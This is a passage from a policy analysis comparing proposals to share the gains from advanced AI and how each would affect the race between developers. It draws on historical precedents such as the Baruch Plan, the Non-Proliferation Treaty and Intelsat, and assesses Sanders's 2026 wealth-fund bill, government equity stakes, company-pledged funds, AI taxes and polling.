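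The old pledge shows how a voluntary promise can fail under the pressure of a race, although it had nothing to do with sharing money. Anthropic had made the promise to nobody in particular, so it could rewrite the policy without anyone's consent. The new condition is close to what the Armstrong model predicts for a developer that has made no promise, since the leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead.

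Anthropic's reason is reasonable, because in the example with two developers, a developer did worst when it held back while its rival sped up. A pledge that took effect only once every competitor had signed, like the windfall clause of Bova and colleagues, would avoid this problem. Anthropic did pause some of its work in August 2026, after accidents with its own models, so a company may still stop for its own reasons.

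### Promises between states

No court can reliably make a powerful country pay, but countries have still tried several times to share dangerous or valuable technology.

#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, including uranium mining, and inspect the rest. It would also spread the benefits of peaceful atomic energy. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the controls were working. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

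The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were settled, and insisted on keeping its veto. Each country was asking the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to give up its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. Neither plan was adopted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

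The United States had also made a promise to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full collaboration after the war. Roosevelt died in 1945, and the next year Congress, with few members aware of the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off while it still depended on the promise. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Full collaboration resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and had less need of American help.

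The comparison with AI is imperfect. The United States was years ahead in 1946, while AI developers are often only months apart, so a leader today may have less to give up. But an AI agreement may be harder to verify, because nuclear inspectors could look for uranium mines and large factories, while a country that agreed to delete an AI model could keep a hidden copy.

#### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered countries without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons. Article IV recognises their right to this technology and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The countries with weapons also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

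Countries with nuclear technology have kept part of their promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to share it for peaceful use. About thirty countries now run nuclear power stations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency helps poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. But in 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries then restricted the technology for enriching uranium, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran and the United States have argued for years about whether Article IV of the treaty includes a right to enrich. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from some of their rules, so India received many of the treaty's benefits without joining it.

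Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, although countries such as Germany and Japan also had American protection. The treaty didn't stop North Korea, which joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It also didn't end the race between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose combined stockpile kept growing for years after the treaty took effect. The bargain worked best with countries that were not close to a bomb or had other reasons to do without one.

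A similar deal on AI would be harder to police. Inspectors can check whether a power station's fuel has gone missing, but the same AI model can help with medicine and with weapons. Dennis and colleagues propose making access to a country's AI conditional on following safety rules. The country could also withdraw access over an unrelated dispute, and they list such coercion among the main problems with sharing.

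#### Intelsat

The United States kept its promise better with Intelsat, the satellite consortium. When Intelsat began in 1964, the American company Comsat had 61 percent of the votes and managed the system. In 1973, permanent agreements replaced the temporary founding ones and limited each member to 40 percent of the votes on the board. Comsat later lost its role as manager.

The United States had a practical reason to accept this. An international telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at both ends, so an American satellite network was of little use without foreign partners. An AI developer can serve its home market without such partners. But advanced AI depends on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, which gives those two places some of the leverage that Intelsat's members had. Most other countries have no comparable leverage.

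Sharing the network didn't stop others from building their own. The Soviet Union built a competitor, and France and Germany developed a communications satellite called Symphonie. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie only if the two countries didn't use it commercially. That helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Their dependence on the United States for launches mattered more to them than their share in the satellites.

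### What would survive a change in the balance of power

In these cases, most of the promises that lasted were ones whose beneficiaries could still do something about a breach. The table applies this to the main ways of sharing AI.

| What others receive | What the winner could do later | When it survives |
|---|---|---|
| A promise of future profits | Refuse to pay | While a court or government can force payment |
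| Access to a model over the internet | Switch it off | While the winner wants something in return |
| Shares in the winner's company | Persuade its government to freeze or seize them | While the host country obeys its own laws |
| A veto over the winner's data centres | Build others without the veto | While the holders can detect and stop this |
| Money paid before anyone wins | Very little | In almost all cases, once the recipient has spent it |
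| Chips and model weights in the recipient's own country | Attack them, or make them obsolete | As long as the recipient can protect and maintain them |

In a country with working courts, shares are much safer than a promise of profits, but they are less safe when the owner and the company are in rival countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The freeze may have been justified, but it showed that property in another country is secure only while relations are tolerable. China would have to consider this before it accepted shares in American AI companies as a reason to slow down.

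Chips and model weights are harder to take back, but they can turn the recipient into a competitor. Early payments are less likely to create a competitor, but the leading developers have lost a lot of money, so most of the profits they might share don't exist yet. They could give equity instead, as OpenAI did with its foundation.

The leader could also pay its rival in instalments. If it owes 20 and pays 2 a year while the rival holds back, a missed payment costs the rival only 2, and the rival can start racing again. This requires much less trust than a single payment at the end. Instalments work only while the rival could still catch up, so the leader would have to hand over most of the money, or some real control, before its lead became too large to challenge.

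## Proposals to share AI gains, and what each would do to the race

Most of the American proposals of 2026 would take shares in AI companies, or tax the companies, and pay the proceeds to Americans. A proposal can spread income well without giving more people a say in what developers do, and one that does both may still leave the incentive to win the race intact. Each proposal below is therefore judged on how it would affect the distribution of income, control over developers and the gain from winning.

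### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a public wealth fund as a one-time tax. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. These companies would owe it 90 days after the bill became law, and smaller ones would owe it once they reached the threshold.

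A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety and another to a representative of labour. Each year the fund would pay 5 percent of its value to the Treasury, for direct payments and for services such as health care and housing.

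Existing shareholders, most of whom are rich, would pay for all this. If American households owned all the stock, in the proportions that Trammell and Patel report, the poorer half of the country would lose about $70 billion of a $7 trillion transfer. If the whole 5 percent went out as equal payments, they would receive about $175 billion in the first year alone.

The bill also gives the commission a lot of control. The tax takes shares in the same proportions as the company has issued them, which presumably means half of each class, including shares with extra votes like those through which Meta's founder controls the company. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone. Shareholders rarely vote on how fast to train a model, so the commission would have to influence that mainly through the directors it helped to elect.

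An equal levy on everything doesn't change each developer's best speed, so the bill would slow the race only if the commission used its votes to do so. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, and the commission's duties include public safety. But its duties also include financial solvency, and it would have no votes in Chinese companies.

The bill would require companies with other businesses to split them from their AI business within 90 days, which could change the race on its own. Google's managers now have something to protect, because its search business would survive a lost race. The managers of a separate AI company would not. In Gan's model, halving the amount every developer keeps whether it wins or loses would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to between 75 and 81 percent. On the other hand, the AI company could no longer spend the profits from search advertising.

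The threshold would also discourage new companies. If a start-up's investors would normally break even when success was worth $5 billion, success would have to be worth $10 billion for them to break even once the government took half the shares. Having fewer competitors would make the race safer in Gan's model, but today's leaders would also face less competition from new companies.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, and The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* mentions the bill without reporting any progress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could still veto the bill if it were reintroduced and passed. Sanders has said he will revive a different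 measure in January, a ban on superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### What the fund would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office values the fund at about $7 trillion and promises more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since an annual payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States. If the fund paid only the 269 million or so adults, each would get about $1,300.

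A fund can pay out 5 percent a year indefinitely only if its investments earn at least 5 percent a year after inflation. Norway's government assumes a return of 3 percent for its fund. The table gives the yearly payment per adult at both rates, assuming that the whole payout goes out as cash and that running the fund costs nothing.

| Value of the fund | 3% payout | 5% payout |
|---|---|---|
| $0.7 trillion (a 5% stake in the same companies) | $78 | $130 |
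| $3.5 trillion (share prices halve) | $390 | $650 |
| $7 trillion (Sanders's estimate) | $780 | $1,300 |
| $35 trillion (share prices rise fivefold) | $3,900 | $6,500 |

The $7 trillion estimate is probably too high. In the critical blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points out that the companies would be worth less once the government had seized half of them with the stated aim of slowing them down.

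Even $1,300 is small compared with what people earn. American workers were paid almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, so the fund's payout would replace about 3 percent of wages. To replace a tenth, the fund would need to be worth $24 trillion. However, it would grow in roughly the situation that people fear. If AI took over so much work that the companies' value rose fivefold, the payout would equal about 15 percent of today's wages.

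Cameron's best objection is that the fund cannot both keep its votes and pay dividends. Technology companies reinvest nearly all their profits, and a 5 percent payout is about ten times what their shares usually yield in cash. If the companies paid 0.5 percent, the fund would have to sell 4.5 percent of its shares every year to cover the rest. Its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 32 percent after ten years and 25 percent after fifteen, however much share prices rose.

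This is a real problem, but Cameron overstates it by calling the two aims contradictory. A holder of 25 percent would still be among the largest shareholders in each company, and the commission might have the most votes in the years that mattered for the race. The commission could also push the companies to pay higher dividends, which would leave them less to spend on computing power. Cameron counts that as a drawback, but a supporter of slowing down would not.

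### Stakes by agreement

President Trump has talked about a public stake since June without making a definite proposal. On 5 June he said the government might take shares in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He promised that "the public will become very rich", Prospect reports. In October he still told TIME only "I might", in an interview quoted by Cameron. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that by the start of December he was considering a stake in the chip designer Nvidia, though he had told CNBC he worried about legal problems.

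The Trump administration's stake in the chip maker Intel shows how such a deal might work. The government bought just under 10 percent of the company in August 2025 for up to $8.9 billion. The stake's value rose to $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The remaining gain is about $120 per American adult, but no one has received any of it. Income from the government's shares has no defined purpose, according to Fortune (2026). No national wealth fund exists, and an executive order cannot create one, as the Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven explains in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

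The government's equity stakes have so far given more influence to the president than to the public. They also don't narrow the gap between winning and losing the race. A government that held shares in only one developer would have a reason to want that developer to win.

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it calls "early and exploratory". By June it had received more than 400 responses. The main idea is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no shares. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to decide together how to finance the fund, including who would pay. Futurism complains that the fund would tie poor people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when programmes such as unemployment insurance already exist.

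Sam Altman's suggestion that OpenAI and its rivals each give 5 percent would supply that missing detail, and it comes to about $130 per adult a year by the calculation above. The suggestion's status is unclear. Cameron cites a Washington Sun report that Altman privately denied having any such plan.

Anthropic went further in October by committing its own shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5 percent of the company if stockholders approve. That stake would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion at the valuations investors were discussing before the planned stock listing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price*. Paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give each American adult $14 to $19 annually, although Anthropic has not promised to pay everyone and may give the money to charities instead.

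Unusually, the fund's share of the company can grow. For every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline it has not yet announced, the board may add another 2 percent of the shares (The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026)). If the company's value rises tenfold, the fund could end up with 15 percent of the company if each step means 50 percent more than the step before, or 41 percent if each step means half of the original baseline.

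A share that rises with success resembles the levy on the prize that slows developers in Gan's model. But the board has discretion over the additions, and no rival has promised the same. Anthropic would also own the fund, so if it won the race, its managers would have a large sum to direct. Larks raised the same objection to a badly drafted windfall clause. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, says the announcement is more a statement of intent than a commitment to act now.

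### Amodei's plan, and taxes on AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes to share AI's gains through taxes and public spending. In the short run, he wants to slow job losses with measures such as tax incentives for employers that keep their staff. He also suggests wage insurance, which would cover the $20,000 difference if a worker had to move from an $80,000 job to a $60,000 one. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he expects many people to need long-term income support, perhaps a basic income. He would fund this support through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, but gives no rates.

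This plan could spread far more income than a 5 percent stake, because taxes can reach the whole economy and can rise as wages fall. It would not change who controls the developers. Amodei addresses control separately, through mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. These rules would bind all American developers, so they would probably do more to slow the race than his taxes. But they would limit only what developers can sell, and a developer could keep improving a model it was not yet allowed to release.

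OpenAI's document, as quoted by Fortune (2026), suggests a longer list of tax increases: on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income, on "sustained AI-driven returns" and on automated labour. These taxes would affect the race in different ways.

A tax on AI use, such as a tax on each token sold, would fall mostly on customers where competition had already pushed prices close to cost. It also might not save many jobs. In the earlier legal example, AI did $1,000 of a lawyer's drafting for $10, so nobody would switch back to the lawyer if a tax doubled the price to $20. Like other taxes on ordinary business, the tax could speed up the race slightly if the winner avoided it.

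A tax on the computing power used to train more capable models would charge developers directly for speeding up. In the two-developer example with a prize of 60, each developer gains exactly 11 by speeding up, whatever its rival does. A charge of 12 on speeding up would stop the race, whereas sharing the prize would stop it only if the winner gave the public at least 44 of the 60. But a tax that stopped the race would raise no money, and the more a tax slowed the race, the less it would raise. Tax inspectors would also need access to data centres to tell training from ordinary use.

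The tax on sustained AI returns is the item on OpenAI's list most likely to make winning less attractive. Only a company with a lasting lead would earn such returns, so the tax would fall almost entirely on the winner. A developer could try to avoid the tax by spending its profits on more computing power and deducting the expense. Unless the rules limited that deduction, the tax might speed up the research it was supposed to discourage.

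A higher capital gains tax would have little effect on the race, because it applies equally to investors in every company. It would also collect nothing from founders who never sell their shares.

### Ownership and power given out in advance

Governments could also give people assets before AI becomes very profitable, so that no one has to persuade the winner to share later. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts, in which each person would own investments individually. If the 5 percent stake worth $700 billion went into such accounts, everyone in the country would start with about $2,000, which would become $20,000 if the shares rose tenfold. Unless the accounts were locked for a time, people who had to sell in the first year to pay the rent would get only about $2,000, and the gains would go to those who could afford to wait.

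Elon Musk offered a small version in October, when he promised one of his SpaceX shares to every American child in 2027 (his AI company is now part of SpaceX). At about $146 each, the shares would cost him a little over 1 percent of his holding. The children would own them outright, which is more than the public would get from a fund that Anthropic owns. But a child with one vote among billions would have no say in the company. Scattered shareholders have influence only when someone, such as an elected trustee, votes all their shares as a block.

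Some proposals would spread power without giving people shares or payments. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. He also wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, possibly by giving judges an off switch. These measures address the fear that AI could let a ruler govern without people's cooperation. A dividend can't address that fear, because such a ruler could stop paying it. The measures would have little effect on the pace of the race, though a government might feel slightly less threatened by a rival whose weapons a court could switch off.

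### People outside the United States

A fund that pays only Americans gives foreign governments no reason to slow down. It could affect them only if its votes made American developers less frightening or easier to catch up with.

The windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford University proposed in 2020, was meant to pay people everywhere. Under its illustrative schedule, a developer would owe about $28 for each person on Earth if its yearly profits were $2.2 trillion, and about $240 if they were $11 trillion. For comparison, the payout from Sanders's fund would come to about $43 a person if the whole world shared it. A payment of $240 would matter a great deal in the poorest countries but very little to a government in Beijing that feared for its security.

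Payments that depend on a country's conduct, like those Dennis and colleagues propose, do more to slow the race, though mainly among weak competitors.

Rich countries can already insure themselves against losing the race by buying shares in the likely winners. Norway's fund manages over $2 trillion and owns parts of thousands of companies worldwide, so Norwegians will receive some of the gains whoever wins. The Windfall Trust, quoted by Financial Express, warns that a national fund may have to choose between the best investment, which could be a foreign developer, and building up AI at home. Buying shares in a foreign leader makes losing less painful, but funding a domestic developer adds a competitor to the race. Countries without savings can't afford either investment.

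Amodei wants democracies to share chips, cyberdefences and AI's economic benefits with one another, and to deny chips and chip-making equipment to their adversaries. He wants membership to be attractive and staying outside to be a disadvantage. Allies would have less reason to build competing systems. For China, the plan would deliberately make second place worse, whereas sharing is supposed to make it better. In the Armstrong model, a plan that doubled the American lead but also doubled the harm of losing would leave the leader's safety unchanged. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and an offer that China found believable could change this result. China would have to accept limits on repression as well as on AI.

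### The proposals compared

Each proposal in the table is judged as its sponsors describe it. The last column covers only how the proposal would change the reward for building advanced AI first, not whether it would slow all developers directly.

| Proposal | Spreads income? | Spreads control? | Lowers the gain from arriving first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Yes, among Americans | Yes, to a commission whose stake shrinks as it sells shares | No, because it takes the same part from winners and losers |
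| Trump's stakes | Not so far, since no rule sends the income to the public | It moves influence to the president | No |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Slightly, with a 5% stake | Undecided | No, if every company gives the same part |
| Anthropic's fund | Slightly, and perhaps only to some groups | No, since the company owns the fund | Slightly, for Anthropic alone |
| Amodei's income support | Yes, if the taxes are large | No | No, if the taxes fall on all profits equally |
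| Tax on AI use | Yes, but customers pay much of it | No | No |
| Tax on training | Very little if it works | No | No, but it makes speed expensive |
| Tax on sustained AI returns | Yes, if someone earns them | No | Yes, if it takes a large part |
| Capital accounts | Yes, if people can't sell too early | Only if someone pools the votes | No |
| Oxford's windfall clause | Yes, worldwide, after enormous profits | No | Slightly at the illustrative rates |
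| Payments to countries that hold back | Yes, to countries with bargaining power | Only if they include votes or technology | Yes, for weak competitors |
| Amodei's coalition | Yes, among members | Partly, among members | Yes for members, but the reverse for outsiders |

The proposals with the most political support in 2026 would do the least to slow the race, as the last column shows. A flat stake in every company attracts support because it is easy to explain and gives no developer more reason to object than another. A levy that slowed the race would have to fall hardest on the leading companies, which have the most money to oppose it.

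### Capital flight, politics and losses

Analysts quoted by The Center Square say Sanders's bill would handicap American companies and drive AI work abroad. But a company that moved its headquarters would still owe the tax if people in the United States continued to manage it, or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. Data centres are also hard to move within 90 days. The bill can't do much, however, about a founder who starts the next company in another country. It might slow the race at home by imposing losses on American developers, while adding a competitor elsewhere.

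Investors would also have to believe that a one-time tax would happen only once. If they saw a one-in-five chance that a later Congress would take half of what was left, they would pay about 10 percent less for the shares. The government could reassure them with a law or a treaty, but they would still have to trust the government, much as developers ask the public to trust them.

Any fund that votes its shares could be abused for political ends. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and days later he announced that Intel had agreed to give the government a stake. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, according to CBS News, while his government considers buying into the company. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

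Sanders's commission has safeguards that Trump's deals lack, including the list from Congress and the limit on members from one party. These might not be enough, because Trump fired members of several independent commissions in 2025, and four members from one party would still be a majority of the seven. A fund with non-voting shares would be much harder to abuse, but it would give up voting power, the only part of the bill that could slow the race. Non-voting shares or a tax are therefore better if the main goal is to spread income, but public control isn't possible without the political risk.

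Prospect raises a different doubt, that the public might receive half of some very expensive businesses that never earn much. Sanders answers that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The fund would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no investment to lose. But people who had come to rely on $1,300 a year would get $650 if share prices halved, possibly in the same slump in which some of them lost their jobs.

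A government can soften such a fall by paying out 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, which is roughly what Alaska does with its oil fund. If the fund was worth $7 trillion for four years and $3.5 trillion in the fifth, each adult would get about $1,170. That would use up 9 percent of what remained in the fund, so the government could not keep paying that much for long. Norway's fund reduces the risk by spreading its money across many investments. An AI fund could do the same by selling AI shares and buying others, but it would lose its votes in AI companies and the extra growth that was supposed to make up for falling wages.

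### What the Verasight poll shows

The research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026. Financial Express reports that 69 percent supported "forcing" AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the majority.

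The article paraphrases the question and quotes only the word "forcing". That word makes the policy sound harsh, so it probably didn't inflate support. The summary leaves out lower share prices in people's pensions, who would control the fund, and how small the payment might be, any of which could change some minds. Support for a new idea also tends to fall once opponents start advertising against it.

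The poll is good evidence that taking half the stock has more than fringe support among voters. It is much weaker evidence about the race, because people who want a share of AI's profits may want AI to develop faster or slower. In a separate AP-NORC poll reported by The National, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. To learn whether a dividend would make people more willing to accept faster development, a pollster would have to offer the payment to a random half of the sample and then ask everyone about speed.
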